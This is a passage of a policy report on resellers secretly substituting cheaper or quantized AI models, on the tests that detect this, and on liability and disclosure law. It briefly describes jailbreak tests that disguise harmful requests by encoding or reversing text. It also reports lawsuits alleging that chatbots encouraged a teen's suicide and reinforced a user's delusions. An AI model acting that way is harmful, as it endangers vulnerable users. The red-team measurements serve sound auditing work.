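The two GPT-5 results are also puzzling because accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points at these endpoints. GPT-5 solves most of these problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. GLM-4-9B is therefore unlikely to have answered most of the requests. Either LLMmap misidentified the model or the services used a cheap one for only some requests.

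The largest drop in quality was at endpoints that LLMmap identified correctly. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, but the versions sold by the three services averaged about 37%. On a legal test, they scored 40 to 43 points below the official model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced.

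The three services also agreed with the official medical answers almost equally often, on 49.57% to 49.65% of questions. This similarity suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or the same faulty setting. Cut-off answers could also explain the low scores, but the cause can't be determined from the audit.

To measure safety, the researchers disguised harmful requests in four ways, including encoding the text and reversing its letters. Another model then scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1.

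| Model and disguise | Test set | Official score | Reseller's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini, encoded text | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 (service A) |
| GPT-5 mini, encoded text | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 (service A) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversed letters | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 (all three) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversed letters | AdvBench | 0.95 | about 0.82 (all three) |

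Two more fully harmful answers to the 100 JailbreakBench requests would be enough to produce the doubled harmfulness score. The larger changes were decreases, and a model that gives poor medical answers may also be worse at helping with crime. The audit is strong evidence that general quality fell, but much weaker evidence that safety did. Lower harmfulness scores can still mislead safety researchers, who may conclude that the official model is less dangerous than it is.

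### What a fingerprint can prove

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a substitution, but not as proof. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and its answers match another, but they don't infer that the operator meant to deceive. Passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest either, because a good imitation could pass, and the service can change models the next day.

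In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about 0.7 false alarms, so chance alone doesn't explain 11 flags. But the rate may be higher for real resellers, which often add their own system prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such prompts can make text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers.

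A second test compared each reseller's answers with the official model's, without trying to identify the substitute. It found a significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons for service A, 14 for H and 7 for E.

### How an outsider can test a model

That second test is Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed for customers who see only text. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sets of answers is then

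D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2·S(P, Q),

where P stands for the trusted model, Q for the endpoint, and S for the average similarity of two answers drawn from the sources in brackets.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the trusted model outputs "yes" 80% of the time while the endpoint outputs it 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model match 68% of the time, two from the endpoint match 52% of the time, and one from each match 56% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − (2 × 0.56) = 0.08. If the two sources behaved identically, it would be zero, apart from chance. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance.

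With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models. It did worse when it could compare only characters rather than tokens, as is usual with commercial endpoints. Using characters, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2026) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester runs the authentic model locally, generates, say, 100 answers to the same prompt, and ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are to that model. If the endpoint uses the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, ranks that bunch together indicate a different model. The prompts can be ordinary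 requests, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognize the test and send the test prompts to the authentic model.

Some endpoints also return the probability the model assigned to each token. A tester can run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the probabilities. Small differences come from hardware and software, but large ones suggest that the weights have changed. This is the most sensitive of the three methods, but like the rank test it requires a copy of the weights, so customers can't use it on GPT-5 or Claude.

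### Why a subtle change takes many queries

Suppose that the official model answers "yes" to a test question half the time, and a substitute does so 70% of the time. If a reseller replaces a share r of the requests, the proportion of "yes" answers rises by d = 0.2·r. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester needs about

n = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 1.96/d²

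answers, assuming the official proportion is already known. Halving the change therefore quadruples the number of queries.

Substitution is much easier to detect if some of the substitute's answers contain something that the official model never writes, because one such answer is enough. If half of the substitute's answers contain it, and a share r of all answers come from the substitute, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r/2)ⁿ. For an 80% chance of detection, this has to fall to 20%.

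| Share of requests replaced | Rise in "yes" answers (points) | Queries needed using "yes" answers | Queries needed with a giveaway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 | 49 | 3 |
| 40% | 8 | 306 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,225 | 16 |
| 10% | 2 | 4,900 | 32 |
| 5% | 1 | 19,600 | 64 |

The rate of one half is invented, but it closely reproduces the results in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). They asked commercial models for random numbers, because each model's answers follow a distinctive pattern, and needed roughly 8, 16, 32 and 64 queries for the last four shares. Closely related models have fewer distinguishing outputs, so the number of queries grows much faster as the share falls.

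Quantization also tends to change many answers slightly without leaving an obvious sign. Customers can therefore detect a crude substitution easily but may miss a change in precision, even though some quantized models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

### Where software tests fail

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods for detecting model substitution against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Asking the model for its name was the least reliable. Other models often gave the wrong name when a system prompt told them they were Meta's Llama, and even truthful answers didn't reveal a model's size or precision.

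Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version had accuracies between 48.70% and 51.65%, about the same as guessing. Benchmark scores were hardly more useful for spotting quantization. On a general knowledge test, for example, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

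Model Equality Testing failed when the provider mixed answers from the two versions. When 8-bit answers made up only 20% of the sample, the test detected them about as often as it raised false alarms.

Even an honest provider's output can differ from that of a local copy of the same model. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own local copy to choose the most likely token every time, which in theory should produce identical text. Across 100 prompts, the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but as of March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them, and a provider under suspicion could stop returning them.

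### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. When the provider loads a model, the hardware computes a hash, a short code derived from the software and weights, and signs it with a key that the chipmaker vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model.

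Cai and colleagues measured the cost of this protection for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Wait for first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | −3% |

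The last row matters most to busy providers because they serve many customers at once. A 3% loss of output would add about $0.0003 to a request that costs one cent to serve. The added cost could differ for a large model that runs on many chips.

Attestation works only if the provider adopts it, and a dishonest provider has good reason not to. Customers also need published hashes for the weights and the software, and only the developer of a closed model can supply the hash of its weights. Customers must also trust the chipmaker instead of the provider. A valid signature shows which model ran, but not whether that model refuses dangerous requests.

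Cryptographic proofs could make it unnecessary to trust a chipmaker, but they have been slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a more practical audit based on such proofs. It also points out that a provider can overstate the number of tokens it used without leaving any sign in the text, so tests of the answers can't detect the overcharging.

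### Ordinary hosts of open models

Shadow APIs aren't representative of the companies that openly host models with published weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from the weights Meta had published, including Perplexity's endpoints for all four models. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimization that could change the answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded. All of its endpoints passed the test.

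A difference in answers is weak evidence by itself that a host swapped the model, because hosts of the same model can also differ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts of the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to differences in quantization and low-level software.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tolerates these legitimate differences. The test measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look very unusual. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The main exception was substitution by the previous release of the same model, which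 the test almost never detected in one setting.

They applied the test to hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies. At the 26 endpoints with ordinary settings, it raised an alarm in no more than 6.9% of audits. This is good evidence that these hosts were not replacing many requests with a clearly different model. It does not show that they served the advertised models at full precision, because the test is designed to tolerate quantized weights. Of the 37 endpoints they listed, eight were known to use 4-bit weights and ten had no stated precision.

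The study also shows that the test can easily flag an honest host. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left out common settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits.

Commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account, show more varied results. Lin, Wan and colleagues examined ten in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Their classifier identified 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, with five at 89% or higher. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

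A vendor's survey found fewer signs of substitution. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports signs of substitution at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints in April, and repeated signs at 2 of the 149 with enough data. The survey used 625 test runs, fewer than four per endpoint on average, so it could easily have missed resellers that replace only a small share of requests.

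None of these figures measures how common fraud is, because a failed test can have several causes.

| Possible cause | What the provider does | What would help to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Knowingly sells one model and delivers another | Repeated matches to one cheaper model, and records showing that the provider knew |
| Undisclosed quantization | Runs the right model at lower precision | Token probabilities or attestation of the exact weights |
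| Faulty setup | Cuts answers short, turns off reasoning or uses the wrong settings | Repeating the test with known settings, and seeing whether a correction fixes it |
| Ordinary randomness | Nothing unusual | Repeating the test, since a chance difference should disappear |

A provider commits fraud only if it knows it is deceiving customers, and outside tests can't establish that. A host may quantize a model openly, or believe that the change makes no difference. A faulty setup can harm users as much as fraud does, even if it saves the provider no money.

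### What the price reveals, and who is harmed

Resellers know where they send requests, but buyers see only a model name and a price. Zhang and colleagues compare this to Akerlof's market for lemons and describe three pricing patterns.

| Their name for it | Sold as | Price compared with official | Closest match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount-substitution | GPT-5 (service A) | The same | GLM-4-9B |
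| Resale markup | GPT-4o mini (service H) | 9% higher | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash (service A) | About 7 times as high | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

None of these buyers paid a low price that might have warned them. Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between price and loss of accuracy (p = 0.49), and they say this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful. The sample is too small to support that claim. By their estimate, adding the equivalent of the official price to what an endpoint charges could plausibly reduce the loss by up to 5.8 points or increase it by up to 2.9.

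A very low price is a reason to suspect that a reseller is substituting a cheaper model, although the reseller may have a bulk discount. GPT-5's official price was $10 per million output tokens. If a reseller pays that price and can run a small substitute for $0.30, it loses money by charging $7 unless at least 31% of the output comes from the substitute. A normal price is no reassurance, because a dishonest reseller can also charge $10, replace all of the output and keep $9.70.

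If buyers expect some cheating and won't pay more than $7, an honest reseller without a discount has to leave the market, as in Akerlof's example. Buyers can avoid this problem by going to the official provider, but many customers of shadow APIs live where it doesn't sell.

When a downstream firm pays a host that delivers the wrong model, the firm's users receive the resulting errors. Suppose a health app uses an endpoint like the ones the three services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions like those in the medical exam, its users would get about 47 more wrong answers per 100 than with the official model. These users didn't choose the host and probably don't know there is one. If the firm tested the official model before launch and then switched to a cheaper host, it may not know about the errors.

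The firm is in the best position to find out, because it can repeat its medical and safety tests on the endpoint it uses. An identity test costs less than a dollar for many open models, but it would not have caught this case, because LLMmap identified all three endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The firm would have to check the answers for mistakes, and it has little financial reason to do so if those mistakes harm its users rather than the firm.

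## Liability under the EU product rules and after Character.AI's bankruptcy

A downstream firm would have more reason to check its supplier's model if it had to compensate the users whom the model's mistakes injure. Liability law can put that cost on the firm, the provider or both. In the decision rule for a single cut, it raises λ, the provider's share of harm:

λ = share of victims who claim × share of claims that succeed × share of the loss that the provider then pays.

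If one victim in five makes a claim, half of the claims succeed and the provider pays those in full, λ is 0.1, as in the earlier invented example. The cut in that example remained profitable until λ reached 0.4, which would happen if, for example, half of the victims made claims and 80% of those claims succeeded.

The number of claims that succeed depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Anderson described a survey of cash machine fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

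The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways too, so it can't isolate the effect of the burden of proof. Bank customers could also see a false withdrawal on their statements, whereas a patient who follows bad advice from an AI may never learn that a cheaper model wrote it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for an injury only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the injuries its product causes even if it was careful. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For a cut in safety, this is the same as the social test, Δp·H > s, so a court that knew all three numbers would find a company negligent for exactly those cuts whose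 added expected harm to society exceeds the savings.

Courts rarely know Δp, and causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose a product injures 400 people per billion requests, at $50,000 each, and a cut that saves $2 million raises this to 500. Nobody can tell which 100 of the 500 injuries the cut caused. The table assumes every victim makes a claim.

| Rule | Provider pays without the cut | Provider pays with the cut | Added by the cut |
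| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for every injury | $20 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Negligence, and no victim can prove causation | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, and every victim wins | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |

A claimant usually has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Each victim here can show only a 20% chance that it did, so all 500 could lose. If courts relaxed the requirement and let them all win, the provider would pay for five times the harm the cut caused, and it might then avoid cuts worth making. Under strict liability, the cut increases what the provider owes by the amount of harm it caused, and no one has to work out which victims it injured.

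Product liability lies between the two. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to show that the product was defective.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

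According to a European Parliament summary, the new rules extend the definition of a product to software and apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9. They cover AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet, and treat the developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a commercial product on such software is still liable for the product.

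The rules apply less clearly to a chatbot's advice. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic skin reaction. The new directive also excludes mere information, so a provider could argue that a wrong dosage from a chatbot is also just information. An injured patient would reply that the software failed to work safely. That seems the better argument, since the directive would otherwise cover very little of what a chatbot does.

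The directive covers only some of the harms that a cheaper model might cause.

| Harm | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| A patient takes a wrong dose on an app's advice and falls ill | Yes |
| A chatbot causes medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| A computer agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| The agent deletes files that a business uses | No |
| A landlord turns a tenant away because of a stereotype in an answer | No, discrimination alone is not enough |
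| A fraudster uses a model to steal someone's savings | No, purely financial loss is not enough |

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have helped some of the victims in the last rows by requiring companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume causation in certain cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These victims now depend on national laws, which differ by country.

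Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it. Several rules make this easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
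- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It must disclose only evidence it holds, so a provider that skipped testing has no results to disclose. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defense, but a provider could hardly rely on it when a few hundred dollars of testing would have revealed a large drop in refusals.

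### A hypothetical injury after a switch to a cheaper model

Suppose a German company sells a health app that runs on an American provider's model. In February 2027, the provider switches the endpoint to a 4-bit version without telling the company. The app then recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller to a user, who takes it and suffers an injury that costs her $50,000.

She can sue the app company, because the definition of a manufacturer quoted by DataGuidance includes anyone who puts their name or trademark on a product. She can also sue the provider as the maker of a defective component. Either company may have to compensate her for her entire loss, and no contract between them can take away her claim.

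She has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The dangerous dose is strong evidence of this if the company sold the app as a source of medical advice. Showing that the full-precision model would have given a better answer isn't enough, since the directive doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a product was probably free of the defect when they released it. They can't use this defense if the defect comes from software or an update within their control. The provider made the switch itself, so it can't use the defense. The app company could argue that the switch was outside its control. But control includes changes that a manufacturer authorizes or consents to, so this argument is weaker if the company requested the model by an alias or signed terms that let the provider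 change the model.

The switch may also count as a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the term means a change in a product's performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. According to DataGuidance, a product substantially modified through software counts as newly placed on the market. A large enough switch could therefore bring an app released before December 9, 2026 under the new rules. Replacing a large model with a small one might qualify, but rounding the weights to 8 bits probably wouldn't.

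If the app company pays the $50,000, it can try to recover the money from the provider. Large providers often cap their liability to business customers, and national law determines whether those caps are enforceable. If the cap were $5,000, the provider's λ for this injury would be 0.1, even though the user received full compensation. The app company would bear the other $45,000, which would give it good reason to test its supplier. But the user first has to suspect the app, and a court may need the provider's records to establish which version answered her.

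### American suits over chatbots and self-harm

American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. Lawsuits over chatbots have again raised the question of whether information can be a product.

Character.AI lets users talk and role-play with invented characters. In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide, sued the company. She alleged that it had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this led to his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

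In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier. Other courts don't have to follow this ruling. No jury has tested the allegations, because Character.AI settled this suit and several other families' suits in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

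Families have also sued OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it before a Google product. OpenAI denied causing his death. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. That suit alleges harm to someone who wasn't using the service.

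The main allegations in these suits concern design, warnings and hurried testing rather than quantization, a fallback model or any other saving on inference. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model at the time, not a cheap substitute, and a shorter testing period brings a launch forward without making each answer cheaper.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company also told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

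The company's finances support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures from the chief executive's declaration. Spending on AI computing fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, then to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Even that was more than the company's revenue from all sources, which peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

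Character.AI made part of the saving by moving inference to cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Koebler describes the result as a worse product that still lost money. This is unusually direct evidence of cost pressure and some evidence of a loss of general quality, but it doesn't show that the service became less safe. Setzer died in February 2024, before the yearly figures show any fall in computing costs.

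Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The two sales would bring in over $52 million, and the company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

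The News International reports that Character.AI still faces private suits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, people injured before the sale generally can't pursue the new owner and have to seek a share of the sale proceeds instead. Secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy, and some wages and taxes are paid first. Injured people then share what is left with the other ordinary creditors, unless the company had insurance that covers their claims. The early filings that Bot Mutiny examined didn't address what would happen to the lawsuits. Families who had already received their settlement money are probably in a much better position than later claimants.

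Suppose, using invented numbers, that $22 million of the $52 million goes to higher-ranking creditors, ordinary debts come to $50 million and injured people are owed $100 million. The remaining $30 million would cover 20 cents on the dollar. If injured people were owed $200 million instead, it would cover 12 cents. The larger claims would not add to the shareholders' losses, because shareholders would get nothing in either case.

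The new owner will be liable for injuries its own service causes, but it is a limited liability company, so its investors normally risk only the money they put in. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that 40 state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety terms to the sale. Such terms could protect future users even if the buyer has little money to pay damages. Character.AI says that it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 and that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards.

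### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how this affects safety. A company with assets A can lose at most A, so it can't pay for more than a fraction A/H of a harm H.

The hundred additional injuries in the earlier example cost $5 million in all, which even a company with $50 million can pay. Suppose instead that a company saves the same $2 million by removing a safety check, and that this raises the chance of a single $1 billion disaster from 0.5% to 1%. The added expected harm is still $5 million, but a small company would pay for very little of it.

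| Provider's assets | Expected payment the check avoids, strict liability | Keeps the check? | Expected payment the check avoids, negligence | Keeps the check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $0.25 million | No | $0.5 million | No |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | No | $3 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $5 million | Yes | $10 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the check cuts the provider's chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.5%, which justifies its $2 million cost only if the provider's assets exceed $400 million. Under negligence, a provider that keeps the check owes nothing if the disaster happens, so the check removes the whole 1% risk and is worth keeping once assets exceed $200 million. Shavell likewise found that negligence can induce proper care in some companies that are too poor for strict liability to do so. Negligence has this advantage only if the court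 can later find out that the check was missing.

A company can also lose its assets between an injury and a judgment. Character.AI's $1 billion valuation was an estimate of its future value, and a court could not have paid victims from it. A provider that loses money every month can expect to have fewer assets by the time a case ends. High inference costs therefore give it a reason to remove a safety check and also reduce what it would pay if the removal hurt someone.

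### Insurance, minimum assets and rules set in advance

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for possible harm before it happens. In the example, a premium that just covered the expected harm would be $10 million without the check and $5 million with it. If the insurer can see whether the check is running and sets the premium accordingly, even the company with $50 million in assets gains by keeping it. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, so the company has no reason to pay for the check, and insurance may weaken its existing incentive. An AI insurer would therefore have to monitor the served configuration throughout the policy.

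Insurers also have little accident history to use in setting AI premiums. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. Compulsory insurance would not work if no insurer offered it at an affordable price.

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. A requirement of $400 million would make strict liability effective in the example, but it would also shut out small companies that run their services safely.

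Another remedy is to let victims recover from wealthier investors or partners. Harrison Dupré puts Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI at $2.7 billion, about 50 times what the bankruptcy sales would bring in. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, but a partner can be liable for its own contribution, which is why the component claim against Google mattered. Wider liability would give investors a reason to check on safety, but it might also make them avoid small AI companies, including careful ones.

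A regulator can require the safety check before anyone gets hurt, and the requirement applies even if the company has few assets. In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that regulation works better than liability when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a suit. But the regulator has to know which checks are worth their cost and inspect the service both before and after release.

### Whether strict liability would deter useful products

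Strict liability can make a useful service unprofitable. Suppose a free health chatbot costs 1 cent per request to run and earns 2 cents from advertising. Its answers are worth 6 cents to the people who use it, and even with every worthwhile precaution, injuries cost 2 cents per request. The chatbot does more good than harm, but a provider that paid for every injury would lose 1 cent on each request. It could start charging users, though some would then go without advice. Under negligence, a provider that had taken every worthwhile precaution would owe nothing and could keep the service free.

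Something similar happened with childhood vaccines in the United States. Several manufacturers left the market in the 1980s as lawsuits multiplied. In 1986, Congress created a no-fault program, now funded by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without driving the remaining manufacturers out of business.

An AI provider may also respond to liability by refusing harmless medical questions, which protects the company but leaves users without useful answers. The EU directive reduces this risk by making the provider liable only for injuries that a defect caused, and by letting a court lower the compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the injury.

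## Disclosure laws and the version of a model that was tested

Someone who sues over a harmful answer may need to know which version of a model produced it, and often only the provider has that record. Disclosure laws could make providers create such records before anyone is hurt. How useful these laws are depends on what they require when a provider tests a model at full precision and then serves a quantized or smaller version, or one that does less reasoning. California, New York and the European Union all have rules for new or modified models, but none clearly requires a new test or a notice after every such change.

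### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither set of required disclosures includes the model's precision, its reasoning effort or the configuration tested.

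SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could count only increases in dangerous abilities, in which case a 4-bit version that refused fewer requests would need no new report. But the developer has to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't.

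A quantized frontier model is still a frontier model under the law, because its count of operations includes the original training run. For a student model produced by distillation, the count includes its own training and that of any model it started from, but the law doesn't mention its teacher's training. A student with a count below 10²⁶ operations could therefore fall outside the law altogether and need no report.

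SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable. A developer might violate this rule if it published weapons-test results for the full-precision model while knowing that its 4-bit version did much worse. If it had never tested the 4-bit version, it could argue that it made the statement in good faith.

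New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's wording on modified versions and also lets developers set the threshold in their own frameworks. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The most important difference from California's law is that a new state office can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could make developers name the configuration they serve without another law. California's final bill dropped a proposal to let the attorney general revise key definitions by regulation, as *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum) explains.

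Both laws apply to the company that trained the model, so a host that only compresses someone else's model has no duties under them. Both could also face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard."

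### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers can show how they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although the code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance." Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code for the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to cover 5 to 15 providers.

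This chapter comes closest to requiring a new test. A provider must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. The provider must update the report if a change has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If it made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the new version.

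The Code's examples of such changes are "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute." They do not include a reduction in precision or reasoning. But the list is illustrative, and the rule also covers material changes in a model's "propensities," which include discriminatory bias and a tendency to use its abilities harmfully. A large drop in refusals would probably count, but the provider would have to test for it to know it had happened.

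Another provision may give the provider a reason not to test. The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and there must be "no known differences" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A quantized or distilled model will often meet the first condition because it is less capable. A provider that hasn't compared the two models' refusals may claim to meet the second, and it would then need no independent outside evaluation or public summary. Published evidence on 4-bit models weakens that claim because it makes a loss of refusals fairly easy to foresee.

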